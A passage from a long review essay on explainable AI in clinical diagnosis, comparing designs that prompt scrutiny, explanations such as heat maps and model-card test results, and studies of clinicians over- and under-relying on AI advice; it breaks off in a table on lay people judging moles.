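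This system gave a single risk score rather than evidence for competing diagnoses, so it differed slightly from what Miller had in mind. Sporsem and colleagues still consider the graph evaluative because clinicians could use it to test the score against their own judgment. They conclude that clinicians trusted the system once they could check it. Prompting scrutiny can therefore also build confidence, which fits the Emory clinicians' wish for reasons they could verify.

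It is unknown whether checking led to better decisions. About one in ten infants in the screening program has cerebral palsy, so a group of nine would typically include only one affected infant. Two of the researchers were also informants in the study, and one of them may profit if the software is sold.

Sporsem and colleagues also warn that the graph could give clinicians a false sense of understanding, because it shows when the predicted risk rose but not why. A clinician who sees a clenched fist at that moment may assume the model responded to it, conclude that the model reasons as she does and check it less carefully in future. When its prediction differs from her judgment, she may look for her own mistake before considering that the model is wrong. The specialist's response to the eighth infant could be an example, since the display led her to question her own judgment rather than the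 model.

### Objections and replies

Critics say busy users will skip the extra step or complete it without thinking. A doctor can type the first diagnosis that comes to mind, wait out a delay or tick every box on a checklist. Miller accepts that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might ignore evidence too, but replies that evaluative AI gives them more control and fits the way they already think, so they have more reason to engage with it. That is plausible, but he argues for it in a position paper and does not test it. The wider evidence is mixed. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven cases, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

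*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a better reply. It argues that people compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the task, and are more likely to check if the task is hard and the explanation is easy to verify. On this view, designers should make checking take less effort, as well as making it harder to avoid. The graph in the Norwegian clinic reduced the effort by directing clinicians to a few seconds of a three-minute video. A heat map of a rash saves the doctor much less effort, because she still has to work out what the highlighted skin means.

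The designs also take time and attention. If a doctor sees 30 patients a day and waits 30 seconds for advice on each, she loses 15 minutes a day. Participants in the meal experiment found the forcing designs more complex than ordinary explanations, and when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues recognize that users may reject such designs and propose using the most effective ones only where they are likely to improve the decision.

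Miller makes a similar concession. When he described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster, but he expects people in experiments to choose whichever takes less work. He recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about. It would suit a cerebral palsy clinic better than a crowded emergency room. Sporsem and colleagues argue that the extra time makes trust and accountability possible when the stakes are high. They advise telling managers early that the work will take longer, since many expect AI to save time.

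The most serious objection is that withholding a recommendation leads to avoidable errors when the system is more accurate than the user. Suppose again that a system is right in 90 of 100 cases and doctors alone in 75. If doctors who see only the evidence are right in 82, they have improved, but eight more patients in every 100 get a wrong diagnosis than if the doctors had accepted the system's answers.

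Defenders reply that the evidence still gives users much of what the system has learned. In the house price experiment, people who saw evidence for all three prices but no recommendation chose the same wrong price as the model 53 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people who saw a recommendation and the evidence for it. When the model was correct, the group without a recommendation chose a different price slightly more often, 24 percent of the time compared with 18.

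That is a good trade only if the system is wrong often enough, and in this experiment it was wrong about half the houses. If the four rates stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the recommendation would give better results under the earlier formula once the system was right more than about 76 percent of the time. At 90 percent, the team would score about 77 percent with the recommendation and 73 percent without it. The real threshold is probably lower than 76 percent, because the formula assumes two options and participants had three prices to choose from. Miller himself says recommendations may be the best way to improve decisions made at scale.

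Defenders of prompting scrutiny can also point to the risk that doctors will lose their diagnostic skills. Ibrahim and colleagues share this worry but accept that losing a narrow skill matters less when the tool is highly reliable, as with calculators and mental arithmetic. This argument therefore becomes weaker as a system becomes more accurate, unless its remaining errors are ones that only a practiced doctor would notice.

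## The case for showing test results instead of explanations

Both approaches so far assume that a doctor benefits from knowing why a system gave its answer for a particular patient. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam rejected that assumption for health care in 2021. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), a response to their argument, summarizes them as accepting that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves over many cases. But they deny that a doctor can use an explanation to judge a single prediction, because she often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense for that patient and has to fall back on intuition.

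On this view, explanations of single predictions can reassure users when the system is wrong, and they give users little to check when looking for errors. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi's research suggests that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Ghassemi proposes basing trust on how well a system has performed in tests instead. Grote discusses this position in *The Allure of Simplicity* under the name reliabilism, the philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right.

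### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map highlights an area but does not show what the model detected there. Suppose the map for the patient with the rash highlights the oval patches. Their shape makes the doctor think of pityriasis rosea, so she may assume the model used their shape too. But it might have responded to their color or to the way the flash lit them. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Ghassemi co-wrote, calls this a form of confirmation bias, in which people assume the model relied on whatever they would have relied on themselves.

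Cinà and colleagues accept this criticism for images. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor recognizes it as a kidney, but she cannot know whether the model did. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and she cannot see the patterns the model built from them.

Afroogh and colleagues repeat an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. An explanation method highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that supported the label "husky" and then the parts that supported "flute", and the two explanations were almost identical. Anyone who saw only the first would probably have found it convincing. Afroogh and colleagues also cite work by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who scrambled what a model had learned and found that some explanation methods still produced similar-looking highlights.

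Even an accurate heat map can be no help to a radiologist who has found a lump on a mammogram. She has to decide whether to biopsy it, and the map only shows her where it is.

Heat maps may also highlight the wrong place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with human experts, and all seven were significantly worse at locating signs of disease. Either the maps were inaccurate or the models had used evidence elsewhere in the image, and a doctor looking at a single map could not tell which. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians studied maps for a model that infers a patient's sex from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They could not identify any clinically meaningful part of the signal that the model consistently responded to. Doctors don't know how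 to infer sex from these recordings, which may be why the physicians had no interpretation of their own to add.

Heat maps do expose some errors. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* had two vascular radiologists rate maps for 33 patients with an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. They rated 26 maps plausible, five moderately plausible and two implausible. One implausible map highlighted structures next to the aneurysm, and the model had missed that this patient was in danger. But the map for the model's only false alarm was moderately plausible, so it would have given a doctor less reason for doubt. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes the same use for tissue samples, where a map that highlights a fold in the tissue or a scanner mark suggests the model has learned the wrong thing. Doctors therefore have good reason to doubt an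 answer when its map is implausible, but a plausible map is weak evidence that the answer is right. In one experiment that Afroogh and colleagues cite, explanations did not help 457 clinicians recognize that a system was biased.

Cinà and colleagues argue that explanations work better when each input has a clear meaning. If a model that reads health records bases its prediction on a patient's blood glucose and body mass index, the doctor can consider whether those numbers matter. But she could still misunderstand why the model used them. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses age, which does not predict default, to correct other inputs that do. An explanation would list age as important, and a loan officer might wrongly conclude that the model treats some age groups as riskier.

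### Relying on treatments nobody fully understands

Doctors have long accepted treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilizes mood. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors trust because of extensive clinical testing, although nobody fully understands how it works. They want experts to test and certify AI systems similarly, so that users can rely on the results as patients rely on a prescribed drug.

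Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. When researchers eventually ran trials, women who had less drastic operations survived just as long.

Insisting on explanations could lead to deaths if the models that are easiest to explain are less accurate, and some writers have called the preference for such models a "lethal prejudice". Suppose again that doctors alone are right in 75 of 100 cases and an opaque model in 90, and that a simpler model is right in 85. If doctors always follow the model, choosing the simpler one means five more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians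 may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. If doctors followed the simpler model in 90 percent of cases and the opaque one in only half, they would be right in 84 of 100 cases with the simpler model and 82.5 with the opaque one. The opaque model's advantage therefore depends on whether good test results are enough to persuade doctors to use it. Cinà and colleagues add that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case choosing the simple model doesn't reduce accuracy.

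They also reject the comparison with drugs, noting that only specialists may operate X-ray machines because the operator has to understand the machine well enough to control the ways it can fail. They think developers can both test and explain a model, and suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam could agree to this use of explanations, since it concerns a model's general behavior. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue against making explainability a moral or legal requirement, partly because current methods often cannot guide what people do.

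### When there is no time to explain

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that people sometimes need trust because they can't get an explanation. In its hypothetical example, a doctor asks an engineer about a random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees. The engineer starts with the mathematics, which means nothing to her. He could have compared the model to asking for second opinions, but he doesn't think of it before the consultation ends.

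Their mathematical model treats explanation as a search. The explainer knows *N* concepts, including the one he wants to explain, and the listener already knows *K* of them. He offers one concept at a time until he reaches one she knows, then connects the new idea to it. On average this takes

expected attempts = *N* ÷ (*K* + 1)

If an explainer has 300 concepts and shares 9 of them with the listener, finding a shared one takes 30 attempts on average. If they share 29, it takes 10. When the system's knowledge grows and the listener's does not, the search takes longer, so the most knowledgeable systems may be the hardest to explain.

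Neither person knows how much they have in common, and each failure suggests that they share less than they hoped. If every amount of overlap seems equally likely at first, the first attempt has a one-half chance of working. The chance for the next attempt falls to a third after one failure, a quarter after two and a fifth after three. Suppose a good explanation is worth four minutes of the doctor's time and each attempt takes one minute. She should give up after the third failure, even though a fourth attempt might work.

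Truong and colleagues did not test the model on people, but most of its assumptions favor explanation. It assumes that both parties are honest and motivated, and that the listener accepts any chain of reasoning, however long. But it treats explanation as all or nothing, whereas a doctor can benefit from a single fact, such as that the system has no information about tick bites.

They do not present trust as a good replacement. Someone who accepts an answer on trust cannot adapt it to new circumstances or explain it to anyone else. She may also trust the wrong system, particularly if a language model gives her a convincing but false explanation. They therefore recommend basing trust on independent checks and a record of reliability in a specific field, as people did with calculators.

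### A one-page label

The doctor needs those test results in a form she can use. A developer could put them on a single page, like the leaflet that comes with a drug. Machine learning researchers call such a summary a model card. The example below and all its figures are invented.

| | Rash system (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggests a diagnosis from one photograph of an adult's rash, for a clinician who will also take a history |
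| Tested population | 4,000 adults at six clinics, none of them in the training data |
| Overall accuracy | 3,600 of 4,000 right (90 percent) |
| Accuracy by skin tone | Light skin: 2,730 of 3,000 right (91 percent). Dark skin: 870 of 1,000 right (87 percent) |
| Patients with Lyme disease | Missed 60 of 200 (30 percent) |
| Answers of "pityriasis rosea" | 340 of 400 right (85 percent). Of the 60 wrong answers, 24 were for patients with Lyme disease |
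| Known failures | Blurred photographs and rashes that a patient has already treated with steroid cream |
| Information it lacks | Tick bites, travel, medicines and other symptoms |
| Not tested on | Children, or photographs from other types of camera |

The doctor already knows that the system's answer is "pityriasis rosea", so overall accuracy is less useful to her than how often that answer is right and what the patient has when it is wrong. Of the 400 patients who got this answer, 340 had pityriasis rosea, 24 had Lyme disease and 36 had something else. If a recent tick bite is 30 times as likely with Lyme disease, as in the earlier calculation, the odds for a patient with a bite are 24 × 30 to 340, or about two to one in favor of Lyme disease over pityriasis rosea. The label therefore gives her good reason to question the answer without explaining how the system reached it.

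She probably won't remember these figures months later, so the screen could show the relevant row beside each answer. Whenever the answer was "pityriasis rosea", she would also see the 24 cases of Lyme disease.

### When the average does not apply

The label gives error rates only for groups, so the doctor can't tell from it whether the answer is right for her patient. If he had no tick bite and nothing else set him apart, she would do best to accept the answer for every patient like him, even though it would be wrong for roughly 15 percent of them. A model's confidence score varies from patient to patient, but it too only sorts patients into groups.

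The rates also change with the patients. Suppose that Lyme disease is three times as common at the doctor's clinic as in the test, and nothing else differs. The system still misses 30 percent of Lyme cases, but now 72 of every 448 patients it classifies as having pityriasis rosea have Lyme disease, which is 16 percent, compared with 6 percent on the label.

A model can also do well in tests for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays from written annotations, image borders and left-right markers rather than signs of disease in the lungs. Such a model could score well on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, then fail at a hospital that marks its X-rays differently. Afroogh and colleagues mention a model for sepsis, a life-threatening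 reaction to infection, that had learned patterns in the hospital's workflow. Its predictions could become unreliable if staff changed their routine.

More rigorous testing would catch some of these problems, but Cinà and colleagues point out that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enroll unrepresentative patients and can quickly go out of date. In their review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) warn that high accuracy on past data does not show that a system is useful for diagnosis, and that performance may fall with new patients or at new institutions.

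### Local testing and monitoring

Supporters of this view can reply that these are reasons for more testing rather than for explanations. Baydili and colleagues call for independent tests at other institutions, tests on new patients as they arrive, separate results for different groups and continued checks once a system is in use. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a clinical review, accepts that heat maps can help doctors but says they should never replace testing on new patients.

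A small clinic would struggle to do this alone. If it tested the rash system on 100 of its own patients and the true accuracy was 90 percent, the result would usually fall between 84 and 96 percent. A test this small would reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one. If Lyme disease was as common as in the original test, only about five of the 100 patients would have it, far too few to measure how often the system misses it. Clinics with similar patients and equipment could pool their results.

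Monitoring also takes time to detect a change. Suppose the clinic buys a new camera and the system's accuracy drops from 90 to 80 percent. The clinic reviews its cases in batches of 100 and investigates if it finds at least 16 errors. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 4 percent of batches when nothing had changed, and would catch the drop in the first full batch about 87 percent of the time. At 30 rashes a week, that batch would take more than three weeks to fill, and by then about ten more patients than usual would have had a wrong answer. The clinic would also have to find out what each patient had, which is difficult because many rashes clear up and the patients never come back.

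Cinà and colleagues want individual doctors to help with this monitoring by reporting explanations that look wrong. If the heat maps for photographs from the new camera kept highlighting the edge of the picture instead of the rash, a doctor might notice on the first day.

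## Whether clinicians follow wrong advice or ignore right advice

The case for building confidence assumes that doctors' main error is rejecting good advice, while the case for prompting scrutiny assumes that it is accepting bad advice. Researchers have found both errors in experiments on clinicians, sometimes at very high rates. But researchers calculate these rates differently, and an experiment's design can make one error far more common than the other.

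### Accepting wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, measured automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, in 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. A random half received the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes these errors as subtle but says a trained doctor should be able to identify them.

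In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, while those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 8 to 20).

The score gives some credit for plausible alternatives, evidence on each side and sensible next steps, but the leading diagnosis counts for far more than any other item. The registry entry gives 18 points for the best answer, 9 for a reasonable one and at most 1 for anything else. The earlier plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave only 2 points for the best answer, so the size of the gap depends partly on the marking scheme.

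The 14-point gap is also an average over all six cases, and both groups had error-free advice on three of them. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. About 70 percent of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the gap was probably even wider among those who read the flawed recommendations.

However, the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can only compare bad advice with good advice. Suppose a doctor would score 75 percent on a case alone, 85 percent with good advice and 57 percent with bad advice. Good and bad advice differ by 28 points, but only 18 of those are harm from the errors, because the other 10 are help she missed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did have a baseline.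 Wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so at least some of the harm is real.

Wrong suggestions did more damage in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists, 25 percent among moderately experienced ones and 46 percent among very experienced ones. The ten correct suggestions may have contributed to this drop, so a hospital that introduces a system with its best cases, as Kraft and colleagues did in the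 sleep study, could make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice.

Clinicians do not always follow wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients received drugs they did not need.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the system

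A doctor who accepts one wrong answer might still notice over time that a system is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the chance to notice this. They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and after exclusions analyzed the answers of 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

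The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. Yet the physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the "lowly sensitive" ones. Afterward they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates, but their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the "lowly sensitive" group.

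The physicians' own decisions made the AI's labels look more accurate than they were. At those treatment rates, about 19 of 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of 30 "lowly sensitive" ones, because fewer of the second group got the drug. A physician who compared these totals would conclude that the AI was right. She could discover the mistake only by comparing the patients she had treated, about 70 percent of whom recovered under either label.

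In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the right answer was zero. They treated so many of the first group that they saw only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. The ratings of 69.5 and 67.6 are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Some physicians may have reported that figure without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. That would explain why they thought a useless drug worked, but not why they thought it worked better for one label than for the other.

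Vinas and colleagues asked the physicians to rate the AI's reliability after the first experiment but not the second, and the average rating was 3.65 out of 5. The ratings did not predict how often physicians gave the drug or how closely they followed the labels, which is consistent with the weak link between trust and reliance in earlier research on automation.

Vinas and colleagues concede that this deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Their training also encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Because the disease was invented, they couldn't know its warning signs the way our doctor knows what a tick bite can mean. The effectiveness ratings are harder to excuse, since the physicians had just seen whether each of 60 patients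 recovered.

### Rejecting right advice

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. They asked 223 dermatologists to each rate 24 skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80 percent accurate. The researchers had made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions.

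The dermatologists were right 64 percent of the time working alone and 65 percent with the AI. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 79 percent of the time. The counts for all 5,352 decisions show why the gain was so small.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 | 2,853 |
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 | 1,384 |
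| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 | 569 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 | 546 |

When dermatologists began with the wrong answer and the AI was right, they corrected themselves in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10 percent. Küper and colleagues call this rate relative AI reliance. When dermatologists began with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 86 percent. The advice misled them 82 times, and they missed 1,245 chances to correct an error.

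The scoring may exaggerate their stubbornness. Küper and colleagues counted a mark near the middle of the scale as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion had come a long way towards the right answer and got no credit for it. But another measure, the weight of advice, does not depend on a cutoff:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

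A dermatologist who starts at 30, sees advice of 80 and moves to 35 has given the advice a weight of 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1. The average weight in this study was roughly 0.1 for both right and wrong advice, and the difference between the two was statistically significant but tiny. The dermatologists mostly stayed close to their initial answers, whatever the AI recommended.

People who trusted the system more accepted more of its corrections but gave up more of their own right answers. This supports Visser and colleagues' argument that a general change in trust affects how people respond to both good and bad advice.

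### Two denominators for the same decisions

Küper and colleagues' percentages are based only on cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. The rates *o* and *u*, which determine team accuracy, cover all cases of wrong advice and all cases of right advice, respectively. Both can be calculated from the table above if every wrong final answer after wrong advice is treated as acceptance of that advice.

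| | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Out of all wrong or all right advice | 56% (625 of 1,115) | 30% (1,251 of 4,237) |
| Out of advice that contradicted the first answer | 14% (82 of 569) | 90% (1,245 of 1,384) |

The second row is the better guide to what the advice changed. By that measure, these dermatologists were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The first row makes them look too credulous because, as in the earlier example, its over-reliance figure mostly counts mistakes that people had already made unaided (543 of the 625).

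*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) uses a third denominator, all cases. It combines six studies in which just over 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and three kinds of endoscopy images or video. In every study, participants recorded a diagnosis and their confidence in it, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the abstract, or 3.5 according to the results section.

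The AI's answer differed from participants' first diagnosis in 27 percent of cases. Participants switched to the AI's answer in 28 percent of those cases and kept their own in the rest, so they changed their diagnosis in only about 8 percent of all cases.

Cabitza and colleagues report the two kinds of error as odds ratios on a logarithmic scale, which convert to approximate shares. The paper's text and table give slightly different averages, but both imply that participants gave up a right answer in roughly one in six cases when the advice was wrong, and kept a wrong answer in about two in three cases when the advice was right. These professionals accepted the AI's corrections more often than the German dermatologists did, but they too were more likely to keep a mistake than to adopt one from the AI.

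Their headline measure is harder to interpret. They define appropriate reliance as the share of all cases in which one of the following happened:

- The participant corrected a wrong answer after right advice, or kept a right answer after wrong advice.
- The participant and the AI were both wrong at first, but the participant's final answer was right.
- Everyone was wrong throughout, and the participant became less confident.
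- Everyone was right throughout, and the participant became more confident.

The average was 28 percent, which Cabitza and colleagues classify as poor. But a score below 50 percent does not mean that doctors misused the advice more than half the time. Suppose a doctor is right in 60 of 100 cases, and in those cases the system agrees with her and her confidence stays the same. Those 60 cases count against her even though she did nothing wrong, so she cannot score more than 40 percent. If her confidence was already at the top of the scale, she had no way to earn credit for them. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's task often fail to capture when a system is useful to clinicians.

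Clinicians may also make little use of a model's good advice because they don't know how to ask for it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model may have rejected its answers, or they may not have known how to ask for them. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, later used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyze each case, compare its analysis with the clinician's and comment on the differences. Clinicians who used it scored 7 to 10 points higher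 than clinicians with conventional resources. The two trials had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many physicians in the first trial never saw the model's best advice.

### Why the results differ

The four main studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate a cause.

| | When physicians saw the AI's output | Share of output that was wrong | Main result |
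|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | On request, while working on the case | Half, in the group with errors | Scores 14 points lower than with error-free advice |
| Vinas and colleagues | Before deciding | Labels carried no information | "Highly sensitive" patients got the drug more often, by 34 and 42 points |
| Küper and colleagues | After their own answer | 21% | Gave up 14% of right answers, kept 90% of wrong ones |
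| Cabitza and colleagues | After their own answer | About 20% in most of the six studies | Gave up about 1 in 6 right answers, kept about 2 in 3 wrong ones |

The order of judgment is the most obvious possible explanation. In both studies that found mostly under-reliance, clinicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Everett and colleagues tested the effect of order by randomly assigning 70 clinicians to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85 percent overall and the others 82 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Committing to an answer first does seem to make clinicians use good advice less.

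Part of that difference may have come from the AI, though. In the human-first group, the model received the clinician's answer and tended to repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48 percent of the time when the clinician went first and 3 percent when the AI did. A clinician who had missed the right diagnosis was therefore less likely to get an independent second opinion. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial doesn't show which order protects better against wrong advice. In the human-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the clinician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

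If a hospital displays advice from the start, its doctors may be less stubborn than the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied, because they will have no first answer of their own to defend.

Of the four studies, only Qazi and colleagues' trial varied the share of wrong advice. One group saw planted errors in half the cases, and the other saw none. The trial shows that errors lower scores, but not whether doctors become more or less willing to follow advice when more of it is wrong. The idea that the share of wrong advice helps to explain the gap between the studies is therefore conjecture. More wrong advice gives doctors more opportunities to be misled, but those extra opportunities alone cannot explain the gap. If half the advice in Küper and colleagues' study had been wrong and the dermatologists had responded as before, the advice would have misled them in about 4 of every 100 cases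 and they would have missed about 15 corrections, so under-reliance would still have been the more common error.

The kind of wrong advice may matter more than the amount. Qazi and colleagues wrote subtle errors into detailed recommendations. Küper and colleagues picked lesions at random and reversed the AI's answer, so some of the errors may have been obvious to a dermatologist. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. That fits Vinas and colleagues' results, since the only way to check a label was to keep a mental tally of dozens of patients. It fits the dermatologists' behavior less well, because they ignored a system they knew to be about 80 percent accurate even though the task was hard enough that they got more than a third of the lesions wrong. They may not have realized how often they were wrong, because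 they learned which answers were right only at the end.

There is firmer evidence that expertise affects how clinicians respond to advice. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, although they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. More experienced dermatologists also gave the AI's advice less weight, but they were hardly more accurate on these images without it. Those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1 percent of the time unaided, compared with 63.5 percent for the rest. In Cabitza and colleagues' studies, the orthopedic specialists who read spinal X-rays deferred most, switching to the AI's answer in 44 percent of disagreements, even though their AI was less accurate than they were on average. Their accuracy also improved the most, by 9 points, but only seven of them took part.

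The consequences of ignoring advice could also affect whether clinicians follow it, but none of these experiments varied them. No patient suffered if a participant was wrong. Küper and colleagues did not pay their dermatologists, who had little to gain by reconsidering an answer. *Do as AI say*, a study of how physicians respond to diagnostic advice, warns that web experiments capture the risks of a decision poorly. In a clinic, a doctor who fears a lawsuit might follow the system so that she can cite its advice in her defense, or overrule it because she is responsible for the decision.

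The amount of work saved by following the advice also differs between studies. Qazi and colleagues' physicians had about 12 minutes per case and could save time by starting from ChatGPT's answer. The dermatologists had already done the work when the advice appeared, so accepting it saved them none. A doctor with a full waiting room and the advice already on her screen is more like Qazi and colleagues' physicians, which is a reason to expect more over-reliance in busy clinics than human-first experiments suggest. Researchers could test this by giving doctors less time per case and paying them for correct final diagnoses.

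## Whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong

Clinicians sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes ignore right advice. A display that makes them more willing to accept any advice reduces the second error but increases the first. An explanation can both build confidence and prompt scrutiny only if it raises acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice.

Suppose that adding an explanation raises the share of right advice that users accept by *r* and the share of wrong advice that they accept by *w*. For a task with two options and a system with accuracy *a*, the earlier formula gives

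change in team accuracy = *ar* − (1 − *a*)*w*

The explanation passes the test if *r* is larger than *w*, but team accuracy can rise even if the explanation fails. If a system is right 80 percent of the time and an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 10 points, the team gains 8 points of accuracy from right advice and loses 2 from wrong advice. Accuracy rises by 6 points, although users are no better at telling right advice from wrong. Telling users to follow the system more often could have had the same effect.

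Passing the test doesn't guarantee better decisions either. An explanation might lower users' acceptance of wrong advice by 10 percentage points and of right advice by 2. If the system is right 90 percent of the time, the team's accuracy would rise by 1 point because users reject more wrong advice, but fall by 1.8 points because they also reject more right advice.

Average accuracy therefore cannot show whether explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. In an eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions first with only a system's predictions and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless lesions they cleared) rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the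 same. The gain favors explanations, but it could have come from judging the advice better or from agreeing more often with a system that was usually right.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight of the 53 reported that these features made the system easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. The counts add up to 60, so at least seven studies found both.

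### Lay people judging moles

Xu and colleagues reported results separately for right and wrong advice. In the larger of their two experiments, 623 lay people each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma. The AI was right about ten of the 12. People were right 69.7 percent of the time alone and 75.8 percent of the time with the AI. Most of the improvement came from harmless moles that they had mistaken for melanoma.

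Each person saw only one of the four displays. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from people's unaided answers.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar cases | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
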